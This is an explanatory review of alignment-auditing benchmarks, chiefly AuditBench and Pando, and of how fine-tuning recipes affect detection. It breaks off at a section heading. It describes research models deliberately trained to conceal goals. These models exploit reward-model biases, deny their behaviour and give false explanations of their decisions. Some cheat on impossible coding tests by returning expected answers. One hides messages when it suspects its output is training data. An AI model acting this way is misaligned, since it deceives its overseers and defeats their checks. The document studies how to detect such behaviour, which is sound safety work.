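An *alignment audit* is a search for unwanted tendencies in a model, such as flattering users or pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend. If an audit finds nothing, the model may be sound, or the auditors may have missed something. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested auditors on a model they had trained to write whatever a *reward model* would rate highly, and to conceal that goal. A reward model is a network that rates responses in place of humans during training, and it has biases that a language model can learn to exploit. Four teams investigated the model without being told its goal, and three of them found it.

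Researchers couldn't use this result to rank tools. No team could repeat the game with a different tool once it knew the answer, and four teams were too few to separate a tool's effect from its users' skill. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) replaced the teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Researchers could now change the agent's tools and measure the effect on its success rate. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning.

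But there was still only one model, and Marks admits in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025) that the team had used it both to improve the agent and to test it. The model was also unusual because its training data included documents that more or less described its hidden behaviour, so an auditor who found one would understand most of that behaviour. A search engine that works well on this model might be useless on one without such documents. Marks proposed judging tools by how much they improve an agent's success across a suite of test models. Building a suite would require a less laborious method, since the first model had taken an estimated 8 to 12 person-months.

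### Fourteen behaviours, each planted in four models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) is such a suite, built from Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and covering 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation, while others depend on the context. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally. Another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. A third hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the context suggests that it is generating training data.

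AuditBench plants each behaviour in two ways. *Transcript distillation* trains the model on conversations in which another model, following instructions, shows the behaviour. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains it on 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour as a known fact about a fictional model called PRISM-4. During an audit, the target model's instructions identify it as PRISM-4.

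When asked about their behaviour, models trained on transcripts confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents on about 51%. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained the models not to confess, using two methods. To make the training examples, they had a Claude model play a model with the behaviour while an AI questioner pressed it to confess. Another model then rewrote any answer that contained a confession. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the AuditBench model to imitate the rewritten answers. *KTO*, which learns from good and bad examples, also uses the original confessions as answers to avoid, and it reduced confessions further. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions combine to give 56 models.

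The KTO models originally had a fault that could have seriously confounded the results. In about 11% of their training examples, the answer to imitate was a user's message, so the models sometimes finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audits and found such replies in 2,240, all but five of which were audits of KTO models. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments.

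### The investigator and its tools

The investigator is an AI agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target model and give it instructions, and it keeps a log of its observations and hypotheses. At the end it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if another language model judges any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every target model with each of 12 extra tools, one tool at a time, and another 16 times with chat alone.

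The scoring is generous because the agent gets ten guesses and can succeed even if nine are wrong. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

Five of the tools are white-box:

- A *sparse autoencoder* is a network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The agent sees short descriptions of the features that were most active on 50 fixed prompts.
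- The *logit lens* takes activations from an intermediate layer and applies the model's final output step to them, which shows the words the model would favour if it stopped there.
- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations.
- *Steering* adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model writes. For honesty steering, the vector v is the difference between the activations for an honest and a deceptive reply, and each activation h becomes h + 0.75v. The other steering tool pushes the model towards the replies it gives when forced to begin with words that invite a confession.

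The black-box tools change how the agent gets text from the target model. *Prefilling* lets the agent write the first words of the target's reply. *User sampling* has the target write the user's side of the conversation, and *text completion* has it continue text outside any conversation. Each of these tools has a *scaffolded* version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, guided by a hint from the agent, and the agent receives all the results together. The last tool is Petri, an auditing program that holds about 318 probing conversations with the target in advance and gives the agent summaries of the 50 most concerning or bizarre.

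Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools on 12 of the 56 models. These 12 had six of the behaviours, each planted both ways, and all were trained with SFT not to confess. The main results cover all 56 models, including these 12.

### What the agent found

| Tool | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
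| Chat alone | 35.5 |
| The same three methods without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0 |
| Petri | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3 |

The three best tools are all black-box. Without scaffolding, the same sampling methods were no better than chat alone, so the advantage comes from the large batches of varied prompts.

Scaffolded text completion ranked first because of its results on models trained on documents. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO, which implies only about 31% on models trained on transcripts. Text completion prompts a model to produce the kind of raw text from which the document-trained models learned their behaviour. Some of its success may therefore come from how the researchers planted the behaviour, and it might not help with a fault that a model acquired in another way.

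The training method also determined whether white-box tools helped. The next table compares the average of the five with chat alone.

| Behaviour planted with | Trained not to confess with | White-box average minus chat alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 |
| Transcripts | SFT | +0.9 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 |

The models in the first row were the easiest to audit, with an average success rate of 51.3% across tools, and those in the last row were the hardest, at 22.2%. On the last-row models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A benchmark containing only first-row models would have made interpretability tools look moderately useful. Six of the 14 first-row models were development models, and no KTO model was, so tuning may explain part of the contrast. The strength of the planted behaviour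 may not explain all such differences, since *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that the training recipe matters even when the target-behaviour rate is the same.

An average over behaviours can also hide what a tool is good for. Petri lowered the overall success rate, but it helped the agent identify models that defer to users who are wrong. The agent succeeded on these models in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 17 with chat alone. On models that care strongly about animal welfare, Petri reduced successes from 60 of 64 to 37. An auditor who could use both approaches would do better than the ranking suggests.

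### From evidence to a correct answer

One of the behaviours, Anti-AI Regulation, is scepticism about regulating AI that appears when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On the version trained on documents with SFT, the agent succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 with the sparse autoencoder. The tool listed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared in the model's answers. This is a good example of how an interpretability tool can help, but the agent did even better with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. The researchers had developed the tools on 12 of the models, including this one.

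With chat alone, the agent rarely identified the model that favours Anthropic researchers, and no white-box tool helped. Scaffolded user sampling, which has the model write messages as if it were the user, produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. On the SFT versions, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for the document-trained model and 14 of 16 for the transcript-trained one. This behaviour was not among the six used for development.

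Tools often produced good evidence without improving the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. They assessed the evidence without the agent, by having a language model judge whether a tool's output pointed to the hidden behaviour.

One reason is that agents neglected useful tools. In two thirds of the runs where they had plain text completion, they never used it. Scaffolding helps partly because one call does work the agent would otherwise have to plan and repeat.

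Poor evidence also misled agents. Honesty-steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent time investigating these. After reading Petri's summaries, agents questioned the target about a third as often as they did with chat alone. In half of these runs, agents used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which hardly ever came up otherwise.

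The agent could draw the wrong conclusion even from good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes peppier as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

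This makes it hard to tell whether a low score is due to the tool or the agent using it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve, so the same tools might rank differently with a stronger agent.

### How many independent tests there are

Each tool's score comes from 56 × 16 = 896 runs. The *standard error* measures how far an estimate would typically be from the true value because of chance. If the runs were independent, the standard error for chat alone would be

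√(0.355 · 0.645 / 896) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. But 64 of those runs concern the same behaviour, 16 on each of four models, and they tend to succeed or fail together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a correction for results that come in such groups. If sᵢ is the score of run i (0 or 1), s̄ the average over all n runs, and SE the uncorrected standard error, the corrected value is

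√( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different runs in the same group. When runs in a group have similar results, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. In one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it tripled.

For AuditBench, a simpler calculation gives a rough idea of the effect. Average the 64 runs for each behaviour and treat the 14 averages as the sample. If their standard deviation is 30 points, the standard error is

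30 / √14 ≈ 8

or five times the first estimate. The 30 points are an assumption, but a plausible one, given that chat alone found the animal-welfare behaviour in 94% of runs and deference to users in 27%. With an average of 35.5%, the standard deviation can't be much above 48 points, so the standard error is at most about 13.

The smaller figure estimates the uncertainty in how an agent would do if it audited these 56 models again. The larger figure is closer to the truth for predicting success on a hidden behaviour outside the set, and reducing it substantially would require more behaviours. With 64 runs per behaviour, chance in the runs contributes at most about 6 of the assumed 30 points, so even unlimited runs would lower the standard error only from 8.0 to about 7.8.

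Fortunately, comparisons between tools are more precise than the individual scores, because every tool faces the same models. If a behaviour is easy to find with one tool, it is often easy with another, and this shared difficulty cancels out when we subtract the scores. For tools A and B whose results have a correlation r, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B )

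If each score has a standard error of 8 points, the standard error of the difference between two scores is 11 points when r = 0 and 5 when r = 0.8. Scaffolded text completion leads chat alone by 22.5 points, which is about two standard errors in the first case and more than four in the second, so its lead is probably real. But only 6.4 points separate the best and worst of the three scaffolded tools, so their order could easily change with a different set of 14 behaviours.

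Two other studies show how to do such comparisons well. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) considers a coding test with 164 problems, where averaging repeated answers to each problem and comparing models problem by problem reduces the standard error of a comparison from 4% to between 1% and 2%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates its error by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of each question together. Applied to AuditBench, this method would sample whole behaviours, keeping the four models of each behaviour together.

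### Unequal budgets

A co-creator of *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that gives every method the same queries, has criticised AuditBench for letting some tools query the target model more than others. Petri could hold hundreds of conversations with the target, while the sparse autoencoder returned results from only 50 fixed prompts.

Petri did worse than chat alone, so its large budget gave it no overall advantage. The criticism applies more strongly to the scaffolded tools. A single call to one of them can return replies to 100 new prompts, and the agent can follow up an idea by calling again with a different hint. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle always analyse the same 50 prompts, whatever the agent has learned. If none of those prompts relates to the hidden behaviour, the tools may have little to detect. The agent can use steering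 on any message, but only on one at a time.

An auditor can reasonably choose whichever tool works best in practice, even if the tools had unequal budgets. Sheshadri and colleagues also put considerable effort into the white-box tools, including several stages of filtering to remove irrelevant output. Their results are a fair comparison of 12 finished tools, but they don't show that access to a model's internals adds little, because nobody tested a white-box tool that could analyse 100 prompts of the agent's choosing.

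A later result supports this caution. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) built a new honesty-steering tool that uses different examples to find the honest direction and applies it in a different way. On the models trained on documents, the agent succeeded in about 83 to 91% of runs with this tool, compared with 35 to 39% with AuditBench's original version and 42 to 44% without steering. It did about as well as with scaffolded text completion on the same kinds of model. AuditBench's worst-performing idea may have just needed a better implementation, though there are no results for the new tool on models trained on transcripts, which are harder to audit.

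### Newer tools tested on the suite

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a tool on one population of models and tested it on another, AuditBench. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, then trained a single *adapter*, a small set of additional weights, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. The adapter was not trained on any AuditBench models, but when they attached it to one, the model often described its hidden behaviour too.

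The agent succeeded in 59% of runs with this adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The 53% is lower than the 58.0% in AuditBench's corrected results, so Shenoy and colleagues probably used the original, faulty KTO models. The adapter's lead could be smaller on the corrected models. The adapter also made 50 of the 56 models state their behaviour correctly at least once, a much higher share than the agent's success rate. This difference may be another case of the tool-to-agent gap, although some models stated their behaviour correctly only rarely.

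In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested a method that works without an investigator agent. They trained a model on 200 examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a fraction of the adapter's weights change. A model that already has a similar hidden behaviour should learn the new one more easily than one that doesn't. The difference was clearest when 10 to 20% of the weights could change. The examples only had to be on a related topic, so an auditor has to suspect a behaviour but doesn't have to describe it exactly.

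They used a smaller set of AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, which are not among the 56. They first checked how clearly each model showed its planted behaviour, using preregistered criteria. They kept seven models, and the method distinguished all of them from the unmodified Qwen3-14B. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that their Qwen models displayed the hidden behaviours, but some may have done so too weakly for this purpose. If a tool found nothing in such a model, it might have failed or there might have been very little to find.

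## Pando: 720 language models with known decision rules

Some models with a planted behaviour will describe it if asked, as AuditBench's document-trained models often did before their makers trained them not to confess. This makes interpretability tools hard to judge. When an investigator succeeds with a tool, it may have revealed something about the model's internals or only suggested a question that the model then answered honestly. If it only suggested a question, asking better questions without the tool would have worked just as well. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the *elicitation confounder* and built Pando to control for it.

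Pando is a population of 720 small language models that answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Zhong and colleagues trained a third of them to explain the rule truthfully, a third to give a false explanation, and a third to give none. A tool that gets useful information from inside a model should still help when the model's explanation is false or missing.

### Planting a rule and an explanation

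Each model makes one of three kinds of decision: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a use of an AI system violates a policy. The input has ten fields. Five have two possible values, such as a car's color (black or white), and five are numbers, such as its price.

The hidden rule is a *decision tree*, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. A tree of depth d uses d of the ten fields, and every path through it tests all d of those fields. Zhong and colleagues generated the trees at random, with depths from 1 to 4, and kept the share of yes answers between 40% and 60%. They trained 20 models for each combination of the four depths, three scenarios and three explanation settings, for a total of 720.

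All the models are versions of Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion weights. Each was trained on 100,000 examples in about 1,000 different wordings, and the tests use a wording that never appeared in training. Zhong and colleagues discarded any model that followed its rule on less than 95% of new inputs. Writing the rule into the prompt would have taken less compute, but then a tool could have succeeded by reading the prompt.

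They illustrate the design with this input from the policy scenario:

| Field | Value | Used by the real rule | Cited in the false explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment phase | Deployment | | |
| Conversation turns | 12 | | |
| Minutes since last request | 5 | | |
| User authorization | Unauthorized | | yes |
| User trust score | 22 | | yes |
| Request complexity | 85 | | yes |
| Estimated risk | 90 | yes | |
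| Tool access | Enabled | | |
| Oversight level | Low | yes | |
| Logging | Off | yes | |

The tree first checks the oversight level. Oversight is low, so it then checks whether logging is on. Logging is off, so it finally checks whether the estimated risk exceeds 70. It does, so the answer is yes. A model with faithful training gives these three facts as its reason.

A model with misleading training also answers yes, but its stated reason is that the user is unauthorized, the request's complexity is above 80 and the trust score is below 50. These facts are all true of this input and may sound more convincing than the real reason, but the answer would still be yes if the user were authorized. Zhong and colleagues trained such models on correct answers paired with explanations from a second random tree that shares no fields with the first.

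The remaining models saw only yes and no answers in training. When prompted for a reason, they usually produce nothing or make something up.

### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let D be the examples an auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Write Acc\* for the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information. Then

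Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

The right-hand side contains the conditional mutual information, which here measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and a yes-or-no answer that is completely uncertain has ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of uncertainty. If the tool provides 0.005 nats, the limit is

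√(0.5 · 0.005) = √0.0025 = 0.05

or 5 percentage points.

To prove this, let η be the probability of a yes without the tool. The best guess is right with probability ½ + |η − ½|. The tool's output changes the probability of a yes to η′, so the average gain in accuracy can't exceed the average of |η′ − η|. By Pinsker's inequality, this change is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. The average of that divergence over the tool's possible outputs is the mutual information.

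If the explanation states the whole rule, it determines the answer to every new input. The mutual information is then zero, and no tool can improve on the explanation.

The limit applies only to the best possible predictor. A real auditor can overlook a pattern in the examples, and a tool that draws attention to it may improve the auditor's accuracy without adding information. A gain over a weak auditor therefore doesn't prove that the tool provides information the examples lack.

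### The same ten examples for every method

Each model has 100 test inputs, half with the answer yes. Every method gets the model's answers to the same ten randomly chosen inputs, and the white-box tools can analyse the model only on those ten. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, receives these examples and one method's output, then writes a rule. An older model, GPT-4.1, uses the rule to predict the model's answers to the other 90 inputs. The accuracy score is the share of these predictions that match the model's actual answers.

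The instructions to GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 are the same for all methods. As a baseline, GPT-5.1 also writes a rule from the examples alone. The elicitation method starts the model's reply with its answer and the word "because", then records the next ten tokens. The white-box methods include gradient attribution, relevance patching, circuit tracing, and two that AuditBench also tested, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders.

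**Gradient attribution** works much as it does for images. A language model represents each input token t as a list of numbers, eₜ. If Δ is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", the token receives

sₜ = ‖∂Δ / ∂eₜ‖

which measures how strongly the decision responds to a small change in that token's numbers. Adding up the scores of a field's tokens gives the importance of the field.

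**Relevance patching**, or RelP, corrects some errors in using gradients to estimate how much each activation contributes to a transformer's output. One error comes from the steps that rescale activations to a standard size. Doubling all the activations doesn't change such a step's output, so if we calculate each activation's contribution by multiplying it by its gradient, the contributions add up to zero. RelP treats the scaling factor as a constant, so the contributions no longer cancel.

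The same calculation also double-counts the product when a network multiplies two activations. If the activations are 3 and 2, it assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12 instead of 6. RelP assigns 3 to each. It also holds attention weights constant.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method as a fast approximation to activation patching and tested it on indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the MLPs of GPT-2 Large, estimates from ordinary gradients had a correlation of 0.006 with actual patching results, compared with 0.956 for RelP's estimates. The improvement was smaller for attention heads. Pando's version of RelP uses the corrected gradient in place of the ordinary one in the formula for sₜ, without swapping activations between inputs.

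**Circuit tracing** tries to recover the intermediate steps as well. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a *transcoder*, a network that imitates a model's MLPs using features that are easier to interpret. For each prompt, they graph the active features, with connections showing how much one feature contributes to another. In one example, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph has a path from each of the last three words of the name to the answer. They caution that the transcoder may use different mechanisms from the original model. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model moved information from one word to another. In Pando, the graphs were so large that Zhong and colleagues kept only features related to the fields and cut the text to about 200,000 tokens.

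### Results

The table gives accuracy in each explanation setting. The last column is an F1 score for whether GPT-5.1's rule names the right fields, regardless of how it uses them. Each figure is an average over 240 models.

| Method | Accuracy, no explanation (%) | Accuracy, faithful (%) | Accuracy, misleading (%) | Fields, no explanation (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
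| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| Elicited explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Examples alone | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Voting by random trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |

Asking models to explain themselves worked better than any white-box tool when their explanations were faithful, but worse than using the examples alone when they were false. In the false case, GPT-5.1 also mentioned the fields of the false rule more often than chance. RelP beat the examples alone in all three settings, by 3.7 to 6.4 points, and ordinary gradients did so by a smaller margin. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and circuit tracing never beat the examples alone by more than half a point.

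The 81.8% probably understates the value of a faithful explanation. The elicitation method recorded only ten tokens, which isn't enough for the three-part explanation in the policy example, and each explanation describes only one path through the tree. The white-box tools were tested without the explanation. The result for faithful models therefore shows that asking for an explanation works better than each tool alone, but not whether a tool would help an auditor who already had the explanation.

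RelP's advantage in accuracy was largest for rules of medium difficulty. At depth 1, examples alone gave 94.4%. At depth 2, RelP reached 90.4%, compared with 83.9% for examples alone. At depth 4, it reached only 60.8%, compared with 57.2%, although it was much better at naming the right fields (56.7% against 34.0%). Knowing the fields isn't enough at that depth, because a tree with four fields has 16 end points, each with its own answer, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them. RelP also helped more when there were fewer examples. With three, it led by about 10 points in the settings with no explanation or a misleading one.

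The last row of the table is a baseline that uses the ten examples without the model's internals. It generates 200,000 random trees, keeps those that agree with all ten examples, and predicts by majority vote. On models with misleading explanations, it did practically as well as RelP. Although this method has the advantage of knowing that the rule is a decision tree, its result shows that GPT-5.1 doesn't use all the information in the examples. Part of RelP's gain may therefore come from helping GPT-5.1 use the examples better. The field scores are better evidence that RelP provides new information, since RelP scored 78.4%, well above the 68.0% for tree voting.

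Zhong and colleagues repeated the car-buying test on models trained with other input formats. The ranking of methods was mostly the same, but the size of the gain varied. For models with no explanation, RelP beat examples alone by 6.3 points in the main version, but by only 2.2 points when the training examples and the tests used the same sentence format.

### What the tools' outputs depend on

One car-buying model has the simplest kind of rule, which is to buy the car if it is used. For a used white BMW, RelP assigns its highest score, 7.85, to the car's condition. Price is close behind at 6.82, and colour is last at 0.91. The logit lens shows that "yes" is already the leading word halfway through the network, which is correct but doesn't help the auditor, who already has the model's answer. The sparse autoencoder's highest-ranked features include "code structure and related programming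 concepts" and "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions", neither of which has an obvious connection to the rule.

Another version of the sparse autoencoder method keeps only features whose descriptions contain relevant keywords. It finds features for a car's condition, but also for its brand and model year. These features are active because the prompt mentions those attributes, whether or not the attributes affect the decision.

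To measure this effect, Zhong and colleagues took the 80 car-buying models with no explanation training and extracted a score for each field from each tool's output. For the logit lens, this was the score of the field's name as a possible next word. For the sparse autoencoder, it was the total activation of features whose descriptions mention the field. They then calculated what share of the variation in these scores is explained by which field it is, how much more is explained by the field's value, and how much more by whether the model's rule uses the field.

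| Method | Which field it is | Value of the field | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |
| Gradient attribution | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Sparse autoencoder, most active features | 0.102 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Sparse autoencoder, favouring rare features | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Sparse autoencoder, ranked by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

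The rule accounts for more than half of the variation in RelP's scores, but less than 3% of the variation in scores from the logit lens and the sparse autoencoders. For example, the logit lens gives a car's condition an average score of −3.3 when the rule uses it and −4.0 when it doesn't, while brand averages −9.5 and −9.9. Condition therefore looks more important than brand whichever of the two the rule uses. With RelP, the average for condition rises from 2.5 to 9.0 when the rule uses it, and the average for brand rises from 3.0 to 10.2.

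Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradients track how the model makes its decision, while the other tools mostly track how it represents the task. They could distinguish these only because they had many models with different rules. In a single model, a high score for condition could mean that the rule uses it or that the tool always scores it highly.

However, the scores leave out much of what the tools produce. The written descriptions of the gradient-ranked sparse autoencoder's features hardly ever mention any of the ten fields, so its score would be near zero even if the features themselves carried the right information. The analysis also doesn't cover circuit tracing.

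### An automated search for a better method

Zhong and colleagues then had Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, try to improve on these results. It tested 78 versions of the auditor in about 25 hours, for around $600. It could rewrite the instructions to GPT-5.1 and combine or modify the tools, but couldn't query the models on new inputs.

The agent started with elicited explanations and ordinary gradients, and switched to RelP within minutes. Later improvements mostly helped GPT-5.1 use the evidence. The agent added a list of simple candidate rules, such as "fuel economy of 32 miles per gallon or less", with each rule's accuracy on the ten examples. It also told GPT-5.1 to start with a simple rule and check it against every example. More than 45 other attempts failed, including several that used sparse autoencoders or attention weights.

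The final version reached 82.7% on car-buying models, compared with 80.7% for RelP. Its lead was 1.4 points in the other two scenarios and 0.8 on models with misleading explanations. Zhong and colleagues suggest that larger gains may require substantially new methods. A single one-day search is weak evidence for that, but it makes it less likely that the other tools failed just because of poorly worded instructions.

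The search also showed that the scores are noisy. On a quick test with four models, the same code scored 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in another, so the agent switched to a set of 40. *How to train your model organism*, which retrained some of Pando's models, reports even larger variation on individual models. Five runs of the RelP auditor on one depth-3 model gave accuracies from 47% to 87%, and nearly every run produced a different rule. On a depth-1 model, all five runs reached 100% accuracy. A single run on one model is therefore weak evidence of how well a tool works, but averaging over 240 models removes most of this noise.

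### From an easy setting to a harder one

Pando is meant to be an easy test. The input labels every fact that could matter, the rule uses at most four of them, and the model nearly always follows the rule. Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that fails here is unlikely to succeed in a real audit, where nobody has a list of the relevant facts.

This argument assumes that Pando is easier in every way that matters to a given tool, which is doubtful for some tools. Zhong and colleagues used existing sparse autoencoders and transcoders without adapting them to the fine-tuned models. Training new ones for 720 models would have taken a lot of compute, but features learned from an ordinary model may not capture a rule added later by fine-tuning.

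Circuit tracing may also have been at a disadvantage because it doesn't explain attention patterns, and the fine-tuning changed only weights in the attention layers, including those that determine these patterns. This can't fully explain its failure, though, since RelP also holds attention patterns constant and did best.

Zhong and colleagues tried to keep some models closer to the original by mixing ordinary text into their training data, and found no significant benefit for the white-box tools. However, on 60 models trained partly on web text, with rules of up to three fields, the logit lens reached 82.8%, compared with 78.4% for examples alone. This lead is about as large as RelP's in the main results, but it could be due to chance with so few models.

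Some tools may also be better suited to a different task. In AuditBench, the sparse autoencoder sometimes helped by listing topics, such as AI regulation, that the investigator hadn't thought to raise. In Pando, every relevant topic is already in the prompt, so listing topics doesn't help. The sparse autoencoder's failure in Pando is good evidence that it can't show which of several known facts a decision depends on, but weak evidence about whether it can find an unknown topic.

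RelP's success may be less likely to carry over to real audits than the other tools' failures. Each field in Pando has its own words in the prompt, so adding up the scores of those words gives the field's importance. In a real conversation, a decision might depend on the user's apparent expertise or tone, which isn't tied to particular words. Real auditors can also choose their own inputs, so they could identify many of the relevant fields without any tool by changing one field at a time and checking whether the answer changes. Zhong and colleagues call such adaptive querying a natural next step.

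## How the training recipe changes the result

AuditBench and Pando both plant a behaviour by further training a finished language model on it. An AI company's own training covers thousands of subjects, and a real fault would emerge as a by-product. If narrow training leaves marks that broad training doesn't, a tool can do well on a benchmark just by finding those marks. Its score would then depend on the benchmark's training method as well as the tool's quality. Karvonen and colleagues suspected something like this when tools that had helped find planted behaviours failed to predict natural ones.

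### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such marks by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on the first few tokens of 10,000 random web texts, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and recorded the activations h in the middle layer. For each position j, they calculated

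δⱼ = average over all texts of ( hⱼ, fine-tuned − hⱼ, base )

This average often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed the model even where that subject did not come up. One way to read the average difference is to insert it into a prompt that has the model repeat words. The model then outputs the word that the difference most resembles. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the most likely words included "Culinary" and "masterful". Another way is to steer the model with the difference. Minder and colleagues did this with a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

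The test covered 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. An AI agent that received these readings and could send five prompts to each model identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the readings did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts per model. The first agent gave a largely complete description of the training (at least 4 on a 5-point scale) for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

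Ordinary chat training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, left few or no such traces. Narrow training could even obscure its effects. The agent still did about as well when the researchers subtracted the raw predictor's activations instead, so that the difference also included all the chat training.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so a model can improve its predictions by always leaning towards that subject, whatever text it is reading. To test this, they removed the lean. If P picks out the part of an activation that lies along δ, the altered activation is

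h′ = P · h(base) + (1 − P) · h(fine-tuned)

If δ points along the first of two coordinates, a base activation of (2, 5) and a fine-tuned activation of (6, 7) give (2, 7). With this change, all three models tested became worse at predicting their own fine-tuning data. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary web text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third became slightly worse, but by about as much as when the researchers swapped activations along unrelated directions.

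One remedy is to mix other text into the training data. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 pieces of web text. Adding 4,000 pieces weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade was no higher than the grade for naming only the general subject. But mixing also made the models learn the false facts less strongly, especially the model whose traces faded fastest. Mixing may have made the behaviour harder to detect, or it may have reduced the behaviour itself.

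### Three behaviours and seven recipes

Separating these explanations requires models that show a behaviour equally often but learned it in different ways. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built such a population around three harmless behaviours: stating eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes when the subject is food, and mentioning submarines when the subject is military.

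Szablewski and colleagues planted behaviours in three ways. The first two, also used in AuditBench, are imitating transcripts that show the behaviour and training on documents that describe it. The third is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. They used each method with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, giving six recipes that start from a finished model.

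The seventh recipe, *integrated* training, uses OLMo2-1B, a small language model whose developers published its training data. The researchers took the stage where OLMo learned from about 378,000 pairs of answers, altered or added less than 2.5% of the pairs, and reran the whole stage. The model therefore learns the behaviour alongside everything else it learns in that stage, as it might learn an accidental fault.

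With two base models, OLMo and Google's Gemma 3 1B, this gives 42 models. Another 14 repeat the cake recipes with the data in a different order, and five repeat submarine recipes with newly generated data, for 61 in all.

### Matching the target-behaviour rate

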